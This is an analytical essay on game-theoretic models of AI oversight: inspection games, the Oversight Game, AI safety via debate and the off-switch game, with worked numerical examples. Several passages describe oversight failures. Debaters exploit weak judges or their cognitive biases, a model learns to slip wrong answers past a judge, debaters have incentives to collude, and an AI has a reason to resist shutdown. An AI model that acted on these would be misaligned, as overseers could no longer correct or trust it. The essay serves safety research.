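Users can also check an AI system themselves. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users and developers interact repeatedly, and users choose among five strategies that differ in when they adopt a system and how often they monitor its outputs. The strength of punishment is a fixed parameter, not a choice made by regulators. Strong punishment favours safe development, while weak punishment lets unsafe strategies persist or even dominate. The model assumes that punishment happens, whereas Alalawi and colleagues set out to explain why anyone would take on the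 burden of punishing.

No model here combines self-interested regulators with a chain of developers, but the models' payoffs suggest a problem. A regulator whose funding depends on adoption has reason to avoid floors so high that firms abandon the product, but that reason doesn't apply to a floor of 0.49, because the product still reaches the market. Users who judge regulators only by whether they enforce their rules would trust this regulator, even though its rule had made the product less safe.

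## Overseers who must decide when to check

Even a regulator willing to enforce its rules can't watch every developer all the time. Each check takes staff and money, so the regulator must decide how often to check, and developers take that into account when they decide how careful to be. Game theorists developed the inspection game to study this problem in arms control, and have since applied it to tax audits, fare dodging and pollution.

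### Violations and inspections in equilibrium

An overseer chooses whether to inspect, and at the same time a developer chooses whether to comply with a safety rule. An inspection costs the overseer k and always exposes a violation in time to prevent the harm. A violation that the overseer misses costs it D, which is more than k. The developer gains g from an undetected violation and pays a penalty f for a detected one. With the overseer's payoff first, the game is:

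| | Comply | Violate |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | −k, 0 | −k, −f |
| Don't inspect | 0, 0 | −D, g |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the developer always complies, the overseer saves money by not inspecting. The developer then gains by violating, so the overseer inspects, and the developer complies again. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. Each player's probability has to leave the other indifferent between its two actions, because a player that preferred one would always choose it.

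If the developer violates with probability p, the overseer loses k by inspecting and an average of pD by not inspecting. These losses are equal at p = k/D. If the overseer inspects with probability q, the developer's expected payoff is (1 − q)g − qf from violating and 0 from complying. These payoffs are equal at q = g/(g + f).

With k = 1, D = 20, g = 4 and f = 16, the developer violates 5 percent of the time and the overseer inspects 20 percent of the time. The overseer's expected loss is 1.

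### Why a heavier penalty doesn't reduce violations

If the penalty f rises from 16 to 36, inspections fall from 20 to 10 percent. If the developer's gain g instead doubles to 8 while f stays at 16, inspections rise from 20 to 33 percent. Violations stay at 5 percent in both cases because the violation rate, k/D, doesn't depend on f or g.

The heavier penalty doesn't reduce the overseer's expected loss, which stays at 1. The overseer loses 0.1 less to inspections but 0.1 more to undetected violations, which rise from 4 to 4.5 percent.

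Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, derived this result for police and speeding drivers. He argued that economists who expected higher fines to reduce crime were committing the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" of treating a rational opponent like the weather. The chance of rain doesn't depend on whether people go out, but police patrol less when drivers stop speeding. In his account, a higher fine deters drivers at first, but the police then notice and cut their patrols, and speeding returns to its old level. Rewards for obeying the law have the same effect as fines.

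Violations fall only if the overseer's own payoffs change. Halving the inspection cost k or doubling the overseer's loss D from a missed violation halves the violation rate to 2.5 percent. If D is below k, the overseer never inspects. In Alalawi and colleagues' model, regulators whose funding depends only on adoption are in this position.

Tsebelis argues that the players don't need to calculate any of this, because the same equilibrium can arise when both sides switch to whichever strategy has been working better. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) also takes an evolutionary approach but, as its title indicates, treats the irrelevance of penalties as a paradox that finite populations can resolve. The order of moves also matters, even when the players are perfectly rational.

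### Announcing the inspection rate first

Suppose the overseer commits to an inspection rate of 21 percent before the developer chooses. Violating would give the developer an expected payoff of 0.79 × 4 − 0.21 × 16 = −0.2, so it complies. The overseer inspects 21 percent of the time and suffers no violations, so its expected loss is 0.21. It can bring this loss as close to 0.2 as it likes by lowering the rate towards 20 percent. It inspects about as often as in the simultaneous game but loses only a fifth as much.

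*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves the general result, which goes back to work by Michael Maschler in 1966. The overseer commits to the inspection rate from the mixed equilibrium, and the developer complies and gets the same payoff as in that equilibrium. The developer is indifferent between complying and violating at that rate, but the overseer could make it strictly prefer to comply by inspecting slightly more.

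Penalties become useful again when the overseer commits to an inspection rate. With f = 36, any inspection rate above 10 percent deters violations, so the overseer's loss falls to about 0.1. An overseer that can inspect only 15 percent of the time can't deter violations when f = 16, but it can once f exceeds about 22.7.

But the overseer will want to break its promise. If the developer is sure to comply, every inspection wastes 1, so an overseer that can reconsider will skip it. A developer that expects this will violate. Von Stengel describes a solution in which a "roulette wheel" determines whether the overseer inspects in each period. The developer can verify the wheel's probabilities but can't see the result before acting.

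### A fixed number of inspections

If an overseer has only a fixed number of inspections, a developer that can count them may wait until none are left before breaking the rules. Melvin Dresher analysed this problem for arms control.

Let a developer plan one violation over ten periods, with g = 4 and f = 16 as before. Von Stengel's formula gives its expected gain:

| Inspections available | Developer's expected gain |
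|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 |
| 2 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.05 |

Two inspections in ten periods amount to a rate of 20 percent, which would remove the gain from violating in a single period, but here the developer still expects to gain 1.43. If the overseer commits to its random schedule, the developer complies while any inspections remain and violates once they run out. An overseer that inspected with an independent 20 percent chance in every period, with no cap, would also make two inspections on average, but its inspections would never run out. Regulators therefore need some slack in their budgets for years when they draw more inspections than usual.

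### Which version fits

Commitment is the better model if the developer learns the inspection rate before acting and the overseer can't easily depart from it. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, assume commitment for safeguards inspections because the inspector tells the other side its procedures in advance. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, also consider it natural for the inspector to lead. The inspector is the obvious first mover because a party with a legal duty to comply can hardly announce that it will violate that duty.

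A law that sets an audit rate for AI developers and requires a public draw to choose the dates would be close to this model. An agency that decides case by case whether an investigation is worth the money is closer to the simultaneous game. Many real overseers are somewhere in between. If a developer thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that the agency will keep to its announced rate, and otherwise expects no inspections, the agency has to announce a rate above 40 percent to deter it. If the developer puts that chance below 20 percent, no announced rate will deter it.

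Both versions also depend on how reliably inspections detect violations. If an inspection detects only half of violations, equilibrium violations double to 10 percent in the simultaneous game, and the inspection rate needed for deterrence doubles to 40 percent. If it detects fewer than one in five, even constant inspection doesn't deter violations. This matters for advanced AI because an overseer may be unable to judge the AI's work.

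### When the system has to ask

The overseer in an inspection game can check whenever it considers a check worthwhile. A person supervising an AI agent that acts quickly and often may not be able to. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, studies a system that people can correct only when it asks.

Overman and Bayati start with a trained AI system whose behaviour stays fixed and add a layer that controls when its actions go ahead. At each step the system proposes an action, and the layer chooses either to play (go ahead) or to ask. At the same time, the human chooses either to trust or to oversee. If the layer asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or shut the system down. Otherwise the proposed action goes ahead, so the human cannot intervene when the layer plays. They deliberately exclude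 forced intervention to represent settings where it is infeasible or too expensive. The off-switch game is the special case with a single decision, a human who always oversees, and shutdown as the only correction.

The game is a Markov game, meaning that it moves through a series of situations, each of which depends only on the previous one and the choices made there. It is a Markov potential game if there is a single score, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's expected total payoff whenever that player alone changes its behaviour. Each player's expected total payoff is then the potential plus a remainder that depends only on what the other player does. In the simplest case, both players receive the same payoff, and the potential is that payoff. Potential games are convenient for machine learning because a player that improves its own payoff also raises the potential,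 so suitable learning methods approach an equilibrium without central coordination.

### Two guarantees

The first theorem also needs the "ask-burden" condition, that the human's remainder doesn't fall when the system switches from asking to playing. This means the human can't get a separate benefit from being asked. Under the theorem, if switching from ask to play in some situation doesn't make the system worse off, it doesn't make the human worse off either.

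Suppose the system gains 3 from the switch. Its remainder depends only on the human's behaviour, which hasn't changed, so the potential must have risen by 3. The human's payoff therefore changes by 3 plus any change in the human's remainder. If being spared the question is worth 1 to the human, the human gains 4. If the human would instead have learned something worth 5 from being asked, the ask-burden condition fails and the human loses 2.

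The theorem compares playing with asking, holding the human's behaviour fixed. If the human always trusts, a dangerous action goes ahead either way, and playing only saves the trouble of asking. Switching from asking to playing then does no additional harm, although the outcome may still be terrible.

The second theorem assumes that both players receive the same payoff, which subtracts a penalty for each unsafe action and smaller penalties for asking and overseeing. It also assumes that at least one pair of strategies is safe, meaning that it avoids every unsafe action. Under these assumptions, if the players use the safe pair with the lowest expected penalties for asking and overseeing, neither can improve the payoff by changing only its own strategy while keeping the outcome safe. This follows because the payoff of a safe pair depends only on those penalties, so any such improvement would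 produce a safe pair with lower expected penalties, contradicting the assumption that the original pair had the lowest.

The restriction to safe changes matters because the game can also have a dangerous equilibrium. Take a single dangerous situation with a penalty of 50 and costs of 0.1 each for asking and overseeing:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| System plays | −50 | −50.1 |
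| System asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Asking only lowers the payoff if the human always trusts, and overseeing only lowers it if the system always plays. The two can therefore get stuck at a payoff of −50, as in a stag hunt, even though they share every payoff. With these numbers they can escape easily, because asking raises the expected payoff once the chance that the human oversees exceeds 0.2 percent.

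### Lava and smart locks

Overman and Bayati first tested the game in a simulated 10-by-12 grid. They trained an agent to reach a goal along dirt paths, then put lava in three places on those paths without retraining the agent. Left alone, the agent walked through all three. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, so each correction was a random choice among the safe moves. The penalty and interaction costs were those in the table above, plus a small cost for each step.

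The layer and the simulated human learned separately over 5,000 rounds of training. The violation rate fell from about 15 percent to zero within the first 2,500 rounds. The rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50 to 28.2 percent, so the players avoided the lava without checking every move. When the players instead had separate penalties, and the penalty for overseeing was ten times the penalty for asking, there were still no violations, with the system asking at about 40 percent of steps and the human overseeing about 32 percent.

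The second test used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants use simulated tools such as email and payment services. Claude Opus 4.5 turned each scenario into a map of about ten steps, including a few risky ones, and estimated the probability of harm at each risky step. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each with its own additional trainable weights, played the system and the human. They trained on 114 scenarios and faced the other 30 as a test. Averages over ten runs were:

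| | System asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps, start of training | about 85% | about 85% |
| Risky steps, after training | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps, start of training | 40–50% | 40–50% |
| Safe steps, after training | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The average test payoff rose from about −20 to +8.4. Overman and Bayati don't give a separate violation rate for this test, but the final rates imply that at least 99 percent of risky steps were checked, and a checked step can't cause a violation in this set-up. The models already recognised most risky steps before training, helped by instructions to choose a check when a task was ambiguous or risky. Much of what they learned was to stop checking safe steps.

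Overman and Bayati calculate the payoffs of fixed strategies in one scenario, where a user asks the assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock. The request doesn't make clear which emails count as invitations or when access should end. They report payoffs of −32 for never checking, −18 for always checking, and +21 for checking only the two risky steps. The last figure seems too high, because it leaves out the 30 percent chance that the first check halts the task and includes the cost of only one check. Calculated the same way as the always-check payoff, it is about +10.5, which is still by far the highest of the three.

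Overman and Bayati set the penalty for checking so that selective oversight would be the best strategy. The experiment therefore tests whether two language models can learn the intended behaviour when the payoff favours it. It doesn't show that real overseers have such a payoff, and the model playing the human never gets tired or distracted. Overman and Bayati leave tests with people to future work.

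### Where the shared incentives come from

The main objection to the first theorem is that it assumes most of what it is meant to guarantee. If the system and the human have the same payoff, whatever benefits one benefits the other.

Overman and Bayati offer a second case, in which the human and the system can have different payoffs and the only correction is shutdown. They assume that the human values the proposed action at least as much as the system does. But for a single decision, a potential exists only if the two values are equal. More generally, both players must gain or lose the same amount when the correction replaces the proposed action. Suppose the action is worth 10 to the system and −5 to the human, compared with shutdown. If the human is ready to oversee, the system gains 10 by playing and the human loses 5. Conflicts like this make people worry about AI autonomy, and the theorem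 doesn't cover them.

They also prove a version for payoffs that are only approximately shared. If each player's private part of the payoff is at most κ per step, and γ is the weight on the next step's payoff relative to the current one, a switch that benefits the system lowers the human's payoff by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). In the lava test with separate costs, κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, so the limit is 200. The penalty for stepping into lava is only 50, so this limit rules out very little.

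Overman and Bayati reply that the conditions are specifications for a designer to meet, not claims about how AI systems naturally behave. The plain-language summary of *The Oversight Game* likewise describes the rewards as designed to make cooperation the natural outcome. This is a fair answer for the layer they train. Its designer needs only a list of unsafe actions and the costs of checking, and doesn't need to know what goals the underlying system was trained to pursue. But a designer can't choose the human's payoff in the same way, and dangers missing from the list don't affect the training. The reply also gives no reason to expect deference from a system that already has different goals and controls when it asks.

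Even players with the same payoff can reach a bad outcome if they know different things. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that is about to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is failing, which the human operator can't see. The grab yields a payoff of −840 if the shelf is unsound and 430 if it is sound. The operator thinks the shelf has a 30 percent chance of being unsound, so she expects a payoff of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and chooses to trust the robot. Asking her would lower the shared payoff by 100. The robot expects her not to intervene, so it doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses.

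If the operator treated a question as a warning, the robot would ask, she would stop it, and the loss would be 100 instead of 840. Tong shows that repeated rounds can help. The operator may learn from accidents, or the robot may ask even though she will ignore it this time, so that she becomes suspicious and oversees in the next round. She could avoid that delay by always checking when the robot asks. In this example, that rule would add no loss, because overseeing itself carries none and a robot with a sound shelf has no reason to lose 100 by asking.

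## Debate as a way to oversee stronger systems

The overseers discussed so far can recognise a bad action when they see it, but an overseer of a more capable system may not be able to. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for people who can't tell from reading it what it will do. If they reward answers that look right, training will produce answers that look right, whether or not they are. One alternative is to reward the model for winning an argument.

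*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A judge picks the winner, who gets 1 while the loser gets 0. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side gains only what the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving et al. describe as an empirical matter.

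### Narrowing a false claim

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but can't do a whole count. There are 6 primes up to 16. One system, the claimant, says there are 7, and the other, the challenger, disputes it. The claimant then has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, the challenger picks a half, and the process repeats:

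| Range in dispute | Claimant's figure | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The claimant's two figures must add up to its previous false one, so at least one of them is also false, and the challenger picks that half. After four splits, the judge only has to notice that 15 is 3 × 5. A claimant that foresees this does better to give the true count, 6, because the challenger then has no false half to pick. A count up to a billion would take only 30 splits.

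Irving and colleagues prove a general version. Their judge is a procedure that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If a single system gives this judge a solution to check, the judge can decide only questions whose answers have short, checkable proofs. With a debate, it can decide every question in the class PSPACE, which contains the questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needed exponential time. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

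The theorem assumes that both sides play optimally, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach this limit.

### Flaws that neither side can find

With small numbers, the challenger can easily find the false half. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in debates between people, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called these obfuscated arguments.

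*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a huge number that is the product of two primes. The claimant says that the number is prime. Both sides know from a fast test that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. The claimant divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. To find a false statement, the challenger would have to factor the number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. If only one range in ten contains the flaw at each stage, a challenger that guesses will choose correctly for six rounds in a row only once in a million debates, so the honest side loses even though both sides know the right answer.

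One solution is to make the claimant write out its entire argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the challenger points to one step and the judge checks only that step. The honest side's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the argument's length.

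People don't always agree, so another version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose a system reviewing research on caffeine and learning leaves out a study because it is flawed, and predicts that 75 percent of people would agree with that decision. If the challenger disputes the prediction, human raters vote, and the system wins if the share who agree is close to 75 percent.

Small errors in such predictions could add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore requires a limit K on sensitivity, meaning that if no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the conclusion's probability changes by at most Kδ. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the protocol no longer reduces human work once K reaches about the square root of the number of steps. Even when the number of judgements doesn't grow with the number of steps, it can be large. With the constants printed in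 the protocol, K = 1 requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, although a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

A more basic limitation is that debate requires a written argument that a person with enough time could check in full. A very capable system may reach correct conclusions for which no such argument exists.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

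Prover-estimator debate still splits a claim into subclaims, but the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. The prover proposes the subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability that each is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim to pursue and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The size of the error determines the payoff. Earlier rounds test whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent with each other, and human judgement settles the final bet.

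Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90 percent chance of being true and labels the overall claim false. If the prover bets that a subclaim's probability should be higher, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that an estimator can hold down a dishonest prover's average payoff in this way with limited extra computation.

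But the estimator can use the same trick against an honest prover. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, the estimator can give each a 90 percent chance of being true and call the conclusion false, with no estimate off by more than 0.1. An honest prover is therefore sure to win only with a stable argument. An argument is stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, for some modest ρ. The ten-step chain has ρ = 10. A claim that most studies support a drug has ρ = 4 if two thirds of the studies support it. The honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim that might come up.

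Stability also affects how many debates training requires. With d rounds, it takes roughly ρ^d debates to see a useful difference between honest and dishonest play. For five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates at ρ = 4 and 100,000 at ρ = 10.

If the prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects true claims but doesn't reward false ones. That is the safer error, but it excludes many mathematical proofs, for which Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest machine checking. The computational bound contains a factor of 8^q for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten. This makes it weakest for arguments that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, as stable arguments tend to. The guarantee concerns average payoffs, so an individual verdict can still be wrong. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability incorrectly.

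### Debates between language models

In many early experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, so debate may have helped mainly by bringing out quotations. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the judge see everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison was with a proposer that argued its case without a critic. The last column gives the change in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions:

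| Debater and judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. This pattern is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it as a general rule. The gap in solving ability doesn't explain which pairs benefited, because the first and third pairs have almost the same gap and only the first improved clearly (by 7.3 points with a simpler prompt).

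Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. The benefit came from having a second opinion, so the experiment gives little support to the step-by-step narrowing that the theorems depend on. The game also wasn't zero-sum, because the proposer and critic could both win.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with opposed payoffs for the two roles. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7 percent of the test problems itself. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without it, compared with 77.3 percent for training on the correct answers. More importantly, the model trained without a critic later learned to get wrong answers past the judge and its accuracy fell, while accuracy with debate stayed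 near its peak.

This worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training. They also found that an extra round could make up for a weaker judge, so rebuttals may matter more in training than Elasky and colleagues' tests of finished models suggest.

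People may benefit more from debate than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate pairs of statements about little-known technologies. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, while hearing a single adviser produced no gain. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, although the fall was not statistically significant.

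### How success falls as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models oversight with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead scores about 91 percent. Each system has a general rating, which determines its rating in a particular oversight game. The paper considers nested oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, nested oversight succeeds 51.7 percent of the time in debate, compared with 13.5 percent in the deception game Mafia, 10.0 percent in a game about backdoors in code and 9.4 percent in a war game. These rates fall further when the overseen systems are stronger.

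Invented numbers show why extra steps help only up to a point. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over a system of equal ability and loses one point of it for each point by which the system is stronger. If every step must succeed, the chances are:

| Total gap | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 | 9% | 25% | 33% |

Smaller steps are individually safer, but taking more of them creates more chances of failure. Doubling the gap lowers the best achievable chance of success from 58 to 33 percent.

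### If the debaters want something besides winning

Two systems that care only about winning can't both gain from a deal, because their payoffs always add up to 1. But suppose each also assigns a value v to getting a particular false answer accepted. A challenger that exposes the answer's flaw wins with probability w and otherwise sees the answer accepted, so its expected payoff is w + (1 − w)v. If it stays silent, it gets v. Silence is better whenever v is more than 1, however likely the challenger is to win. This calculation doesn't show whether the two systems could rely on each other to keep such a bargain.

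Kenton and colleagues found that training raised accuracy even when the model had been prompted to misbehave. This is mildly encouraging, but a prompt is probably easier to override than a goal learned in training.

Debate can also fail without collusion. Both sides are often copies of one model, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones. If neither copy can recognise a flaw, neither will point it out. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with a single prover, which would at least rule out collusion between debaters.

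Debate's accuracy also depends on the debaters' training target. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) considers a responder that minimises its worst-case losses. In the worst case, no reply changes the judge's verdict, so the responder loses every round and even a useless strategy counts as optimal. In the paper's example, debate makes many mistakes under this target but few if the debaters minimise regret, which is how far they fall short of the best they could have done.

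### If the judge's errors follow a pattern

A judge's random errors weaken the incentive to be honest, but predictable ones can reverse it. For example, there are 25 primes up to 100, but a judge might be right about every number except 91 (7 × 13), which she thinks is prime. A claimant that says 25 loses, because the challenger can steer the debate to 91. A claimant that says 26 can count 91 as the extra prime and win. The judge is right about 99 percent of the numbers but gets the count wrong every time. If she instead made mistakes on a random 1 percent of checks, the honest side would win 99 percent of debates. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong about a limited set of questions.

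In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether human judges make predictable errors. They had 369 people read debates between language models about the culprit in a detective story. When one side used a style of argument designed to exploit a bias, verdicts shifted towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The style helped whether that side was right or wrong. The size of the shift may not be typical, because the researchers kept only debates in which the style had swayed at least one model judge. Also, only one side used the style, whereas training would probably teach it to both. The advantages might then cancel out, but the judge would be reading two manipulative arguments.

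A varied jury might help if its members make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that weighted voting raised human accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, but no method of combining model judges produced a significant gain. Human judges may become less useful, though, because their advantage in knowledge shrinks as models learn more. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed earlier work on simple oversight methods and concluded that its good results were probably partly due to human evaluators knowing things the models didn't.

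## The off-switch game and the assumptions behind its result

People usually know what they want better than the AI systems they oversee do, even though those systems may know more about the world. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed how this advantage can give an AI system a reason to accept shutdown.

A system with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. As Stuart Russell, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game", puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The paper proposes a system that pursues a human's preferences without being sure what they are. If the human reaches for the switch, the system has evidence that it was about to do something the human doesn't want.

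### Three choices and one shared payoff

The system is considering an action and moves first. It can

- act at once, bypassing the human
- switch itself off
- wait, which means telling the human what it plans and letting her either allow the action or switch the system off.

The human and the system share a payoff, which is U if the system takes the action and 0 if it is shut down. The human knows U, but the system has only a probability distribution over it. Waiting does not reduce this payoff.

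Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the system waits, a rational human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The general proof is just as short. With a rational human, waiting is worth U when U is positive and 0 when it isn't. That is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average can't be lower than the average from acting or from switching off. The incentive to wait is

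Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) ≥ 0,

where E stands for the expected value. Δ is also the smaller of two quantities. One is the harm that the human is expected to prevent, which waiting gains over acting. The other is the benefit that she is expected to let through, which waiting gains over switching off. In the example these are 4 and 6, so Δ is 4. It is above zero whenever the system thinks that the action could help and also that it could do harm.

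The theorem is a version of the standard decision-theory result that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. The system learns from the human's choice whether U is positive. If it could find this out itself before deciding, it would also get 6, so the information is worth 4 to the system, and it gets that information free by waiting.

The incentive to wait shrinks as the system becomes more confident. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.99, acting yields 9.8 and waiting 9.9. If it is certain, the two payoffs are equal, so it has no reason to prefer either.

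The off-switch game is a small example of an assistance game, in which a human and an AI system share a payoff that only the human knows, so the system has to learn about it from her behaviour. Most AI assistants instead learn from human ratings of their outputs. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), a system in an assistance game has no incentive to deceive people, because its success depends on what they want and not on the feedback they give. But few developers train systems this way. One obstacle is that the method needs a model of how people respond to an AI system's actions, and the models in earlier work can differ greatly from real people. The off-switch theorem also depends on such a model, since it assumes that the human never presses the switch by mistake.

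### A human who makes mistakes

Let the human make the wrong choice with probability x, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − x) − 0.4 × 10 × x = 6 − 10x.

Waiting yields more than the 2 expected from acting only if x is below 0.4, which is also the system's chance of being wrong if it acts. More generally, if the action is good with probability p above one half, acting yields 20p − 10 and waiting yields 10p − 10x, so the system defers only if x is below 1 − p. When the possible gain and loss are equally large, the system leaves the decision to whichever is less likely to be wrong, the system or the human.

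If the human presses the off switch at random, her choice contains no information about the action's value. With any fixed chance of pressing, waiting yields a fraction of the payoff from acting, so it can't beat the better of acting and switching off. For example, if acting yields 2 and she presses half the time, waiting yields 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to lightning, and argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

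People are more likely to err when little is at stake, so the paper also considers a human who allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

At β = 0 she is always right, and as β grows her choices approach a coin flip. The system's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

Δ = σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × (chance of being overruled).

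Responsiveness is how much the human's chance of allowing the action rises for each unit of U. The last term is what the system would lose if she overruled its best guess at random. The other term is what it gains because her choices depend on U.

For this pattern of errors, the condition for waiting simplifies to β < σ²/(2|μ|). If μ is positive, the system believes the odds that the action is worth +u rather than −u are exp(2μu/σ²). The odds that the human judges an action of that size correctly are exp(u/β). At every size u, her odds are better than the system's if β is below the limit and worse if it is above. So the system again defers to the human only when she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

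With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 10, the system defers for any β up to 25, even though a human at that limit misjudges an action worth 2 about 48 percent of the time. If the standard deviation is 2 instead, the limit drops to 1, so the system defers only if she misjudges the same action at most 12 percent of the time.

A designer might therefore make the system less certain than the evidence warrants so that it waits more often, but this can lower the payoff for both players. Suppose an action is good 95 percent of the time and the human errs 20 percent of the time. Acting yields 9 on average and waiting yields 7.5. A system that believes the action has only a 60 percent chance of being good will wait, and both players lose 1.5. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the payoff was highest when the system's uncertainty matched the evidence, and strengthening its incentive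 to wait caused a larger loss when it had more actions to choose from.

### Errors of other kinds

Because the human has only two options, any form of irrationality comes down to some probability of picking the worse one. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, use this to cover any belief and any pattern of errors. They need only five numbers: the chance p that the action is good, its average gain G if it is, its average loss L if it isn't, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case, r₊ for good actions and r₋ for bad ones. Waiting is then worth

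p × r₊ × G − (1 − p) × (1 − r₋) × L.

(The printed theorem has r₋ where it should have 1 − r₋, but the proof uses the correct term.) Waiting is better than acting if the human would prevent more harm than benefit.

Whether the system should defer to the human depends on how much is lost when each of them is wrong, as well as on who is wrong less often. Suppose an action gains 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 50 otherwise, so that always acting yields 0.49 on average. Suppose also that the human wrongly stops 2 percent of good actions and catches only half of the bad ones. She is wrong about 2.5 percent of the time, whereas a system that always acts is wrong 1 percent of the time. Waiting for her decision still yields more, 0.72 on average, because most of her mistakes only forgo a gain of 1, while each bad action she stops avoids a loss of 50.

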